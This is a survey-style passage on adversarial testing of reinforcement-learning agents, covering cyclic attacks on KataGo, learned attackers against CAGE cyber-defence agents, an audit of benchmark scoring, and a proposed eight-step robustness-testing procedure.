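The table shows the main results. The last column gives the attacker's training compute, including that of any earlier attackers it was built from, as a percentage of the victim's.

| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, undefended | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| | Original | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
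| December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 network | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| $v_9$, after nine rounds | $a_9$ | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | $a_9$ | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
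| | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first two defences gave some protection, mainly when the victim searched a lot. The undefended network lost more often with ten million visits than any of the three defended KataGo networks did with 65,536. There is much less evidence of progress at low visits. The atari attacker took about 500 GPU-days to win over 60 per cent of games against $v_9$ at 256 visits, less than the original attacker needed to learn to exploit the undefended network.

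The high-visit figures are also limited by the strength of the attackers. At 65,536 visits, the December 2023 network lost 27 per cent of games to the attacker trained against it, but 35 per cent to the large-ring attacker, which had trained against a later network. The atari attacker's 4 per cent understates $v_9$'s worst case even more, since $a_9$ won 59 per cent at the same number of visits.

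A long period without improvement also doesn't show that an attacker has reached its limit. The atari attacker's progress had stalled when training ended, but the original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits. Tseng and colleagues say they can't predict how much more training would be needed.

As a share of the compute used to train the victim, the attack on the May 2024 network took slightly less than the original attack, at 9 per cent compared with 10. In absolute terms it took more, 3,671 GPU-days rather than 2,223, but the compute used to train KataGo had almost doubled in the meantime. Most of the 3,671 GPU-days went into attackers that already existed, and the new training took just 293, or 0.7 per cent of the victim's total. The smaller figure is relevant only to someone who already has the earlier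 attackers, not to someone starting from scratch.

Training the vision transformer's attacker took 467 per cent as much compute as training the victim, and the final stage alone took about 73 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that changing the network doesn't remove the cyclic weakness, but it doesn't show that attacking the transformer takes little compute.

On the inference-compute measure, the defended victims still struggled against the strongest attackers, needing more extra search to beat them than to beat copies of themselves. They did fairly well against the gift and atari attackers. None of the victims is human-robust, because an amateur taking over at the right moment could avoid almost all losses to these attackers.

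### Why the same weakness keeps coming back

Every attack that worked reliably at high visits was a version of the cyclic attack. The versions differ in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the small group inside it, but a person who can deal with one can deal with nearly all of them. KataGo's defended networks had each trained on many versions and still failed on new ones, so in Go, protection doesn't reliably carry over even within one family of attacks.

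Cyclic attacks may dominate partly because most of the attackers started training from one that already used them. The atari attacker started from an early version that didn't, and it still found a cyclic attack, which is better evidence that the weakness is easy to find. But the gift attacker started from the same early version and found a non-cyclic attack, so other weaknesses may have gone unnoticed.

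Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely cause. A program that only plays itself always faces an opponent with the same strength and misconceptions. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, neither loses by misjudging one. Tseng and colleagues propose testing training methods that use a varied population of opponents, like the methods discussed for Laser Tag.

No experiment has isolated self-play as the cause, and Ju and colleagues' results suggest that it can't be the whole explanation. They trained both of their 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one still had an attack probability of 70 per cent. A simpler possibility is that large rings are rare in both human and self-play games.

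Wu favours this kind of explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview adapted from a podcast. Rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups fail on rings, and the network has trained on too few rings to learn the exceptions. Wu says the added examples have helped KataGo correctly judge the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for anyone to cover them all.

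Tseng and colleagues see two ways to improve adversarial training. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so faster attack methods would let a victim train against many more attackers. Better learning methods might let the victim generalise from a few examples, as people do. They also suggest updating the victim while attackers are still searching for weaknesses, so that an attacker no longer has a fixed target.

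The KataGo project released transformer networks in mid-2026, after these tests. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that they give significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, which overturns the earlier finding that transformers were weaker than convolutional networks at Go. AI Sensei also reports that they misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer remained vulnerable as its play improved, so finding out whether the 2026 networks are any safer would require training a new attacker against them.

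## Network defenders against attackers with new actions

Attackers on computer networks keep acquiring new tools. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, gave a simulated attacker two actions that the network's trained defenders had never encountered. Two scripted attackers had never reached their target against these defenders, but attackers trained with the new actions disrupted it on up to 73 per cent of steps. One defender, which had won a competition, did almost as badly against a learned attacker with no new actions. Retraining the other defender stopped nearly all the disruption, but the paper reports no test of the retrained defender against a new attacker.

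### CAGE Challenge 2

The experiments use CAGE Challenge 2, a 2022 competition that Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) describe in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. It simulates a factory's computer network of 13 machines in three zones. The user zone has five machines of little importance. The enterprise zone has three servers that support the user machines, plus a machine for the defender. The operational zone has three ordinary machines and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run.

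The attacker starts in control of one user machine, and the defender can't remove it from there. The attacker explores the network, breaks into other machines, takes full control of them and moves towards the operational server. Once it controls that server, it can disrupt the factory's service at every step.

The defender sees alerts and scan results but not the true state of the network. At each step it chooses one of 145 actions. It can inspect a machine, set up a decoy that wastes the attacker's time, or remove an intruder who doesn't yet have full control. It can also restore a machine to a clean state, which removes any intruder but interrupts legitimate users. Its reward at each step is

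$$r=-0.1\,(h-1)-v-b-10\,d$$

where $h$ and $v$ are the numbers of ordinary machines and servers under the attacker's full control, $b$ is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. A perfect defender scores 0. If the attacker disrupts the server for 60 steps, the defender loses 600 points from the last term alone.

The organisers supplied two scripted attackers. BLine has the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander doesn't have the layout, and takes over every machine it can in one zone before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing. Almost every defender in the competition scored a perfect 0 against it, so those defenders weren't restoring machines without cause.

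The winning defender, CardiffUni, has one policy trained against BLine and another trained against Meander. A hand-written rule decides which attacker is present and uses the matching policy. According to Kiely and colleagues, a single policy trained on one attacker does poorly against others, while one trained on all of them does worse against each than a specialist would. They argue that switching between specialists avoids both problems.

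### Attackers that skip half their turns

CardiffUni's rule can choose the wrong policy when the attacker matches neither script. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) introduced "sleepy" versions of BLine and Meander, which have a 50 per cent chance of doing nothing on each turn and otherwise follow the script. In the worst case, CardiffUni lost about 21 times as many points as usual, a 1,982 per cent fall in its score. Against the sleepy Meander, its rule chose the policy trained for BLine.

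A slower attacker should be easier to stop, and King and colleagues' own defender did score 50 per cent better against the sleepy BLine than against the normal one. Against the sleepy Meander, it scored about the same or slightly better. The defender used a single policy trained on both BLine and Meander, so it had no rule for choosing between specialists. It also represents the network as a graph of connected machines. King and colleagues credit the graph for the result, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the single policy.

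The same defender's score dropped to −1,950.72, about the same as acting at random, when King and colleagues changed the order in which the simulator listed the machines. The scores of two of their other models, which process each machine in the same way wherever it appears in the list, changed by less than 2 per cent, but the paper reports no sleepy-attacker scores for those two. Coping with an unfamiliar attacker is a separate ability from coping with an unfamiliar network, and these experiments don't show both in one defender.

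A defender trained against one of the two original scripts can do badly even against the other. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, used a faster copy of the challenge to train a defender against BLine alone. It scored −19.0 against BLine and −104.1 against Meander. A defender trained on both scored −40.2 against BLine and −79.2 against Meander. The researchers also reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security and found that 23 did not address conditions that change over time. The most common omission was to assume that other parties, such as the attacker, never change their behaviour.

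*General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) reports better transfer. Its defender scored −15.93 against BLine after training on Meander, and −20.76 against Meander after training on BLine. But the study used only the scripts that came with the challenge, because designing a new attacker is difficult. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes another attacker, RedSwitch, which starts as Meander and changes to BLine after a random number of steps. RedSwitch is a dynamic adversary, but the defenders may have trained against both of its tactics, and the timing of its switch doesn't depend on what the defender does.

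### Flooding and a quieter break-in

Nobody has to write a strategy for a learned attacker. Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers against two frozen defenders, CardiffUni and KEEP. KEEP comes from King's team and appears to be the attention-based model in the 2025 paper. That model was one of the two that handled the reordered list. KEEP scores −14.9 against BLine and −16.8 against Meander.

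The attackers could use two new actions:

- Service flooding. The attacker overloads a machine with traffic. It can't make progress on that machine while the flood lasts, so the main use of flooding is to distract the defender.
- A stealthier break-in. The defender's monitoring detects an ordinary break-in 95 per cent of the time and the new kind 10 per cent of the time.

The change in detection matters more as the number of break-ins grows. Suppose an attack needs three break-ins and monitoring detects or misses each one independently. The chance that all three go unnoticed is $0.05^3$, or about one in 8,000, with ordinary break-ins and $0.9^3$, or 73 per cent, with the new kind.

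Potteiger and colleagues tested four versions of the challenge: the original, one with flooding, one with the stealthier break-in, and one with both. All four change the attacker's policy, and all but the original also change what the attacker can do. The original is therefore the only version in which a loss is a failure under the rules the defender trained for.

### Rewarding the attacker for progress

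Potteiger and colleagues tried giving the attacker the usual reward, which is the defender's reward with the sign reversed, but without the penalty for restoring machines. Under this reward, an attacker that holds three extra user machines for 100 steps earns 30 points, while one that disrupts the operational server for 60 steps earns at least 600. This strongly favours disrupting the server, which is the right goal, but an untrained attacker rarely completes the long sequence of steps needed to reach the server, so it seldom receives the large reward and has little to learn from.

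Their alternative rewards intermediate progress using a behaviour tree, a structure common in robotics that divides a task into ordered parts and records whether each part is running, has succeeded or has failed. The attacker earns points for moving from the user zone to the enterprise zone, then for reaching the operational server, and then for continuing to disrupt it. If flooding is available, the attacker must first flood at least three machines.

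One set of attackers received only these rewards, while another also received the part of the tree they had reached as an input. With both new actions available, this input helped the attackers learn from fewer games on average. Their final success was 14.5 per cent higher against KEEP and about the same against CardiffUni.

Each attacker trained for 1.25 million steps (500 rounds of 25 episodes, with 100 steps per episode). King and colleagues trained their defenders for 10 million steps. Potteiger and colleagues trained four attackers of each kind and reported the best one. This is reasonable for finding a defender's weaknesses, but the table doesn't show how often training succeeds.

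### A weak attacker makes a defender look safe

The table gives attacker success, the share of steps on which the attacker disrupts the operational server. The scripted attackers scored 0 throughout.

| Defender | Version | Ordinary reward | Progress reward | Progress reward and stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | Original | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| | Flooding | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| | Stealth | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
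| | Both | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Flooding | 0 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| | Stealth | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| | Both | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The most damaging result for CardiffUni, the competition winner, is its 0.66 in the original version. The attacker had the same actions as BLine and Meander but used them in a way that CardiffUni couldn't handle. With the ordinary reward, the learned attacker managed only 0.03, so a tester who tried only that reward could truthfully have reported that CardiffUni had withstood an attacker trained against it.

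With KEEP, flooding could also have been mistaken for harmless, because the attacker trained on the ordinary reward scored 0. With the progress reward, success rose to 0.43. With both new actions, it was 0.15 for one kind of training and 0.63 for the other. Training an attacker against the finished defence is therefore not enough to test it if the attacker learns badly.

In the original version, the learned attacker never disrupted the server when KEEP was defending. This result is more convincing because the same training method succeeded against CardiffUni, but it rests on a few short training runs. The attacker still did harm, and KEEP lost more than twice as many points against it (−42.1) as against either scripted attacker (−14.9 and −16.8).

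The strongest attackers in the table are probably weaker than the worst case. Adding flooding can't weaken the best possible attacker, because it can choose not to flood. Yet against CardiffUni, attackers' success fell from 0.66 to 0.61 when flooding was added. Against KEEP, it was 0.73 with stealth alone and at most 0.63 with both actions, so the worst case with both is at least 0.73.

The progress reward itself may be partly to blame. It pays nothing for later stages until the attacker has flooded three machines, even if flooding them wastes time. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, speed up training with a different method, potential-based reward shaping, which avoids this kind of bias. It gives each state a score $\Phi(s)$ for how far the attack has got and adds the following to the reward when the attacker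 moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of an episode, these additions cancel over the episode except for the starting value. They therefore change every attacker's return by the same amount and leave the best attacker unchanged. A behaviour tree that rewards flooding, however, could change which attacker is best.

It is also unclear why flooding works so well against KEEP. Potteiger and colleagues describe it as a diversion, which would mean that KEEP uses its actions on the flooded machines. But floods also produce observations that were absent from KEEP's training, and these might disrupt its decisions in other ways. The published results include disruption and reward, but not a count of the actions KEEP took during a flood.

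### Retraining KEEP

Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP separately for each version of the challenge, against a mixture of the learned attacker, BLine and Meander. They left out CardiffUni because its hand-written rule didn't fit the training method. The table gives KEEP's reward before and after retraining, with the learned attacker's success in brackets.

| Version | Learned attacker, before | Learned attacker, after | BLine, before / after | Meander, before / after |
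|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −42.1 (0) | −35.9 (0) | −14.9 / −17.8 | −16.8 / −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 (0.43) | −21.3 (0) | −14.9 / −19.1 | −16.8 / −21.5 |
| Stealth | −757.5 (0.71) | −55.2 (0.08) | −14.9 / −24.9 | −16.8 / −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 (0.63) | −39.7 (0) | −14.9 / −21.2 | −16.8 / −18.8 |

With both new actions, retraining recovered 854 points against the learned attacker but lost 6.3 and 2.0 points against the scripted attackers BLine and Meander. That trade is worthwhile if attackers have the new actions and use them often. In the original version, retraining gained 6.2 points against the learned attacker but lost 2.9 against BLine and 4.3 against Meander, so the benefit depends on which attacker the defender faces.

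The losses against the scripts, which Potteiger and colleagues call marginal, are small compared with the gains but not by the standards of the competition. The scripts don't use the new actions, so these scores can be compared with those of the original entries. Over 100 steps against BLine, KEEP's original score of −14.9 was near the middle of the entries, and its score of −24.9 would have placed it close to the bottom.

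The two measures of harm don't quite agree. At 10 points per disrupted step, a success of 0.43 over 100 steps should mean a loss of 430 points, but KEEP lost 392.4. After retraining in the stealth version, a success of 0.08 should mean a loss of 80 points, but KEEP lost 55.2. Potteiger and colleagues may have changed the penalties or counted disrupted steps differently. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main result, but it makes the exact figures less certain.

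### The attacker missing from the table

Potteiger and colleagues don't report training any new attacker against the retrained KEEP. The learned attacker in the "after" column appears to be the one KEEP was retrained against.

The experiment shows that KEEP can learn to handle a particular attacker that uses flooding and stealth, even though a defender might have had no effective response. It doesn't show that KEEP has become robust to attacks that use these actions in general. In the earlier tests, every defended Go program also did well against the attacker it had trained to beat, then lost to a new one.

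The missing test needs no new method, because the training algorithm can already update either side while holding the other fixed. Potteiger and colleagues could freeze the retrained KEEP and run the attacker's training stage for another 1.25 million steps. Testing KEEP against attackers they have already trained would take less computation. They trained four of each kind and selected the best, so KEEP probably never faced the other three. Its results against those three would show whether it had learned to counter more than one attacker. They would not replace the missing test, because those attackers were trained against the old KEEP.

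### Letting both sides keep learning

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, argue that attackers and defenders should train against each other where possible, which might reveal new attacks before anyone uses them on a real network. Their paper draws on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. They accept that a fixed attacker is useful early on, when researchers are still finding faults in their software. But they expect defenders trained only on fixed attackers to fail elsewhere, and they want simulators to support attackers that behave randomly, switch strategy and adapt. They ran no experiment to test this advice, though the results for CardiffUni fit it well.

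Hicks and colleagues also warn against elaborate rewards for defenders, because a defender may learn to collect points without protecting the network, and that flaw would carry over into the policy that goes into use. The progress reward for attackers is only a means of finding weaknesses, and testers can judge the result by whether it disrupts the server. However, this reward could steer every search towards the plan its designers had in mind, so that other attacks go undiscovered. Potteiger and colleagues acknowledge that their tree relies on expert knowledge and manual design.

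Training both sides together usually involves more than alternating between two policies. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a procedure in which each side keeps a growing set of policies. Researchers measure how every attacker does against every defender and use the results to calculate an equilibrium mixture of policies for each side. They then train a new attacker against the defender's mixture and a new defender against the attacker's, and add both to the sets. The process stops when neither new policy improves on its side's existing mixture.

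The amount of simulation grows quickly because every defender policy is run against every attacker policy. Ten policies on each side make 100 pairs, and 20 make 400, each of which needs many simulated episodes. Lanier and colleagues reduce this computation by simulating the pairs most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the rest with a learned model. On two network-defence simulators, this method gave the least exploitable mixtures when only a few pairs could be simulated.

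The stopping rule brings back the problem of weak attackers, because if training fails to find a good attacker, the process stops and the defender looks secure. Palmer and colleagues use a version of the same procedure, and Miles (2024), in *AI vs. AI*, reports results from a closely related framework on CAGE Challenge 2. Miles measures exploitability as the attacker's gain from switching from its current tactics to the best new ones that training can find. Exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50, which Miles describes as "red unable to win".

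True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current tactics and gain zero. A value of −12.50 means the newly trained attacker did worse than the attackers already in the set. The defender may have become very hard to beat, or the attacker may have trained poorly. On the same challenge, Potteiger and colleagues raised an attacker's success against CardiffUni from 0.03 to 0.65 by changing the reward, so poor training is a realistic explanation.

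## What a network-defence benchmark score measures

CAGE Challenge 4, a later competition in the same series as CAGE Challenge 2, ranks defenders by their mean reward per episode. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited this score and found that an attacker that had no new actions but behaved differently multiplied the losses of two well-known defenders by about six. The score also changed when the attacker and defender stayed the same, because of random seeds and a penalty for repairs that the competition's reward tables omit.

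### A larger network and a scripted attacker

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulated network, which belongs to a military organisation. It has a headquarters, two deployed networks and an undefended contractor network, where the attacker starts. The number of machines and their weaknesses change from episode to episode. Five defending agents, each with a partial view, work together for 500 steps. They lose points when simulated users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. A team that does nothing scores −6,592.68.

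The stock attacker is a script that records whether each machine is known, scanned, under partial control or under full control. It picks a machine at random, then draws its next action from a fixed table of probabilities for that machine's state.

The two reference defenders are KEEP and H-MARL Expert, chosen because other researchers can run them. This KEEP is a set of graph-network policies trained for Challenge 4, not the network that Potteiger and colleagues attacked in Challenge 2. It came fifth of 14 entries, with a score of −193.68. None of the four teams that finished above it released their code or trained networks. H-MARL Expert appeared after the competition and scores −129.53. A fixed rule determines when its agents investigate and when they repair, and trained policies make the remaining decisions.

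### The same actions in different proportions

Rice and colleagues hand-wrote a more single-minded attacker called Wrecker. After scanning a machine, it tries to break in with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the stock attacker. Once it has partial control, it tries for full control with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. With full control, the stock attacker may spend half its turns looking for more machines, while Wrecker spends 5 per cent of its turns looking and the rest doing damage. Wrecker also weights its choice of next target, with 64 per cent of the weight on machines it already fully controls.

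Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −842.76. For KEEP, tests against intermediate attackers separate the effects of the two changes.

| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Stock | −187.32 |
| Wrecker's action probabilities, random targets | −316.62 |
| The same, with 4% of the weight on controlled machines | −325.11 |
| 16% | −539.17 |
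| 32% | −773.08 |
| 48% | −928.16 |
| 64% (Wrecker) | −1,115.65 |

The action probabilities lowered KEEP's score by 129 points and the target priorities lowered it by almost 800 more, so most of the damage came from the attacker repeatedly returning to machines it already held. A defender could in principle have prevented most of this damage. A simple rule that saw the true state of the network and restored any machine the attacker had reached scored −274.88 against Wrecker, though real defenders don't have that information.

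Adding more attackers to the test would not have been enough to expose the problem. KEEP also faced eight scripted attackers from the Trident project, and seven of them did less damage than the stock attacker. Its average score against all eight was about −129, which looks better than its official result.

Rice and colleagues chose Wrecker's settings without any search, so −1,115.65 is only an upper bound on KEEP's worst score against an attacker with these actions. They also trained KEEP further against Wrecker in three runs, which raised its score against that attacker by 72, 109 and 26 points, a small part of the 928 points it had lost. Against the version of Wrecker with 32 per cent priority, two of the three further-trained defenders did worse than the original KEEP. The runs kept KEEP's original learning rates, so better-tuned training might recover more.

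### Attackers that search for a weakness

Trident searches for attack strategies. Its planner, a language model with seven billion parameters, generates a strategy from a summary of earlier attacks, and a second model turns the strategy into code. The code replaces the parts of the stock attacker that set its action probabilities, set its target priorities and handle observations. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each frozen defender and compared it with an attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

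| Defender | Stock attacker | Ordinary RL attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202.34 | −311.11 | −2,083.68 |
| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −271.88 | −849.85 |
| Another H-MARL version | −940.87 | −314.52 | −2,241.72 |
| MARL, a simpler team of agents | −171.09 | −262.13 | −1,716.73 |

Trident did nearly twice as much damage to KEEP as Wrecker had, although the two studies used different trained copies. Against H-MARL Expert, Trident did barely more damage than the handwritten attacker (−849.85 compared with −842.76). Trident probably did not find the worst case for either defender. Its planner is small by current standards, and its training reward counts successful attack steps, with more points for taking control of a machine than for disrupting it, whereas the defender's score depends mainly on disruption.

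Against the second H-MARL version, the ordinary learned attacker did only a third as much damage as the stock script, even though it could in principle have imitated that script. Testing with the learned attacker alone would therefore have made the defence look much stronger. As with the network attackers in Challenge 2, training against the finished defence did not guarantee a strong attack.

Masukawa and colleagues report an average degradation of 628 per cent, which is hard to interpret because each percentage depends on the defender's starting score. H-MARL Expert lost 717 points, a degradation of 541 per cent, while the other H-MARL version lost more points (1,301) but degraded by only 138 per cent.

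Two studies from another group show even more clearly how much a result depends on the attacker. In one of them, *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) tested H-MARL Expert over 200 episodes per attacker. Attackers that combined a language model for planning with reinforcement learning for individual actions broke into at least one machine in 91 to 100 per cent of episodes. The best of 14 language models working alone did so in 30 per cent. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning alone never did, because it learned to repeat one scanning action. The researchers had designed the reward for the combined attacker and did not tune it for the attacker that used reinforcement learning alone.

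Later in the year, Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a reinforcement learning attacker with separate planning and action levels and a different reward, described in *No One Architecture Fits All*. It disrupted at least one machine in up to 78.5 per cent of episodes against the H-MARL Expert defender, compared with 18.0 per cent for the best attacker made only of language models. The first study alone might have suggested that H-MARL Expert was safe from attackers that use only reinforcement learning.

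The order reversed in a different simulator with 1,010 machines. There the language models disrupted a machine in 55 per cent of episodes and the reinforcement learning attackers in none. The reinforcement learning attackers got into the network but almost never gained full control of a machine, while the language models often did. The zero therefore reflects a failure of the attackers' training, not a secure network. These percentages can't be converted into competition scores, because an episode counts as a success whether the attacker disrupts one machine once or many machines repeatedly.

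### Identical policies with different scores

KEEP draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities. The competition's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the environment but not for these draws, and a different early action can change the rest of the episode.

To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 environment seeds, with a new policy seed each time. The policy's own draws produced a standard deviation of 59.39 points within an episode. Differences between episodes produced only 21.03. The policy's share of the variance is therefore

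$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2+21.03^2}\approx 0.889$$

or 88.9 per cent, with an uncertainty interval from 71.6 to 99.8 per cent. A few unusually variable episodes contribute a lot. Without the five most variable, the share is 72.0 per cent.

The same figures give the standard error of a 100-episode mean:

$$\frac{\sqrt{59.39^2+21.03^2}}{\sqrt{100}}\approx 6.3$$

Two runs of the same policy on the same environment seeds differed by up to 14.9 points, while the top two leaderboard entries were 4.65 points apart. If those entries vary as much as KEEP does, a tester would need to run each for about 1,500 episodes, instead of 100, for that gap to reach two standard errors. The 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is far too large to be explained by this noise.

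Testers can also make KEEP always take its most probable action, which lowers its score from −187.32 to −552.22. Published tables often don't include which setting the testers used.

A defence's score also varies with the random seed used to train it. KEEP's released training code starts every episode from the same network layout and generates 25 episodes per update, but learns from only five of them. Rice and colleagues varied the layouts, kept the five episodes per update and trained KEEP from scratch with three seeds. The three copies scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, compared with −191.34 for the released version. If a new defence beat one retrained copy of KEEP by 50 points, the gap might therefore be due to that copy's seed.

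### Paying for repairs that never happen

Defenders lose a point for each Restore, the action that returns a machine to a clean state, as they did in Challenge 2. The benchmark's reward tables don't list this penalty. KEEP requests 77.46 Restores per episode, so the penalty makes up 41.4 per cent of its loss against the stock attacker, compared with 27.3 per cent for H-MARL Expert. This difference in Restore penalties accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points separating the defenders. Penalising defenders for taking a machine out of service is reasonable, but a reader who doesn't know about the penalty could attribute the whole gap to how well the defenders protect users.

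The penalty also applies to Restores that never run. In Challenge 4, a Restore takes five steps. If an agent starts one at step 10 and requests another at each of the next four steps, the simulator discards all four requests without an error and logs the agent as sleeping. It still deducts a point for each request, so the defenders lose five points for one Restore.

An agent can avoid this by checking whether it is busy, but the competition's documented observations don't include that information. KEEP and H-MARL Expert get it through their own code. Rice and colleagues switched off the check in each. KEEP's score fell by 99.58 points, to −286.90, and H-MARL Expert's by 145.98, to −282.41. H-MARL Expert's score became more than twice as negative even though its agents carried out the same actions at every step in all 100 episodes and nothing on the network had changed. The gap between the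 two defenders shrank from 51 points to 4.

Dropped actions can distort not only a defender's score but also researchers' conclusions about how easy it is to direct. Rice and colleagues built the audit's tools to study how much a supervisor could help each defender, using a scripted rule that ordered extra Restores. At first the rule gave orders without checking whether the agents were busy. Under Wrecker, it recovered 48.7 per cent of the extra loss for KEEP and 14.0 per cent for H-MARL Expert, and they concluded that H-MARL was harder to direct. But only 35.8 per cent of the orders to H-MARL had run. When the rule gave orders only to idle agents, it recovered 67.3 per cent for KEEP and 58.7 per cent for H-MARL, and most of the difference disappeared.

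Attackers can lose actions in the same way, because a break-in takes four steps. The attackers in *No One Architecture Fits All* choose an action at every step, and Rice and colleagues note that the paper doesn't report whether these attackers first check if they are busy. If they don't, the defender may have faced a weaker attack than the researchers intended. Nobody has measured this effect on attackers.

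### What a score needs beside it

Rice and colleagues examined the competition leaderboard and four sets of results published in 2026. None gave all the information needed to compare its numbers with the others. For example, one study reported that 61 per cent of KEEP's repairs were correct, compared with 71 per cent for the study's own defender, but did not define "correct". KEEP scores 45.6 per cent if a repair counts as correct only when the attacker was on the machine, and 71.6 per cent if an earlier alert about the machine is enough.

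The reported figures for another defender, HC-MARL, are a score of −146.2 and, in separate trials, about 230 Restores per episode. At a penalty of one point each, those Restores alone would subtract more than the total reported loss. Either the score omits this penalty or the scored runs used far fewer Restores.

The symbol ± has two meanings in these scores. Trident's ±1.42 for KEEP is the variation between three runs of 500 episodes each, while H-MARL Expert's published ±44.60 is the variation between single episodes.

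The audit ends with five things to report beside every score:

- The exact trained defender and code version, and whether it is the released copy or a retrained one.
- How the policy chose its actions, the environment and policy seeds, the number of episodes, and what any reported spread measures.
- What counted towards the score and on which version of the network. For a measure of correct repairs, this includes the definition of "correct".
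- The attacker.
- Whether action counts include requests or only completed actions, how many Restores the defender requested and completed, and whether the simulator charged for them all.

This checklist would make scores comparable, but it doesn't require a strong attacker. A paper could satisfy all five items by testing against the stock attacker alone, which would not reveal the losses that Wrecker caused.

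### The same omissions in 66 other papers

McFadden and colleagues' review of reinforcement learning for security found these problems well beyond one benchmark. Two reviewers checked each of 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 faults. Every paper had at least two of the faults, and the average was 5.8. The review leaves out systems with several learning agents, so it doesn't cover the Challenge 4 defenders. The counts below are numbers of papers.

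| Fault | Clearly present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled | 28 | 19 |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 |
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 |
| Hidden information treated as visible | 20 | 20 |
| Incomplete description of the task | 4 | 35 |
| Changing conditions ignored | 23 | 13 |
| Unclear whether the learned policy caused the gains | 15 | 18 |
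| No good reason given for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 |
| Task modelled incorrectly | 17 | 6 |
| Assumptions that can't hold in practice | 10 | 9 |

Stopping before training has settled, the most common fault, can reverse a comparison. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without its busy check, the version without the check was ahead by 454 to 1,654 points after 100 updates for all four training seeds. From 200 updates on, it was behind for all four.

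McFadden and colleagues recommend training at least five policies and reporting how much they vary. They also tested the order in which the two sides move, an assumption that few papers would mention. In their fast copy of Challenge 2, a defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 when it moved first and −72.7 when the attacker did.

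## What a test against dynamic adversaries requires

Rice and colleagues' checklist makes two scores comparable, but testers who follow it can still choose an attacker that never finds the defence's weakness. So a test of robustness also needs rules for the attacks. Each of the eight steps below addresses a mistake or gap in one of the earlier cases.

### A procedure in eight steps

1. State the threat model. Write down what the attacker may change, by how much, what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may spend. The dispute over rotated Atari pictures turned on what the defences had promised to withstand.
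2. Cover several attack families. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent did far better against PA-AD, a newer attack, than against Robust Sarsa.
3. Attack the whole defence. In the driving tests, the attacker took the gradient through the bare policy and ignored the filters in front of it.
4. Train fresh attackers once the defence is final. The hardened robot runner held the original attacker to about 10 per cent of games, then lost to a new attacker trained in the same way.
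5. Repeat step 4 after every update to the defence. KataGo's May 2024 network had almost stopped the previous two attackers, and the next one still won 75 per cent of games.
6. Vary the environment and the attacker separately, then together. Peng and colleagues retrained their bystanders and changed their number at the same time, so nobody can tell which change defeated PATROL.
7. Rerun the old attacks. In matching pennies, a victim retrained to beat the latest attacker becomes open again to the one before.
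8. Report clean performance, safety violations, recovery time and cost beside the return under attack. On HalfCheetah, max–min training improved the worst case but cut the ordinary return by more than two thirds.

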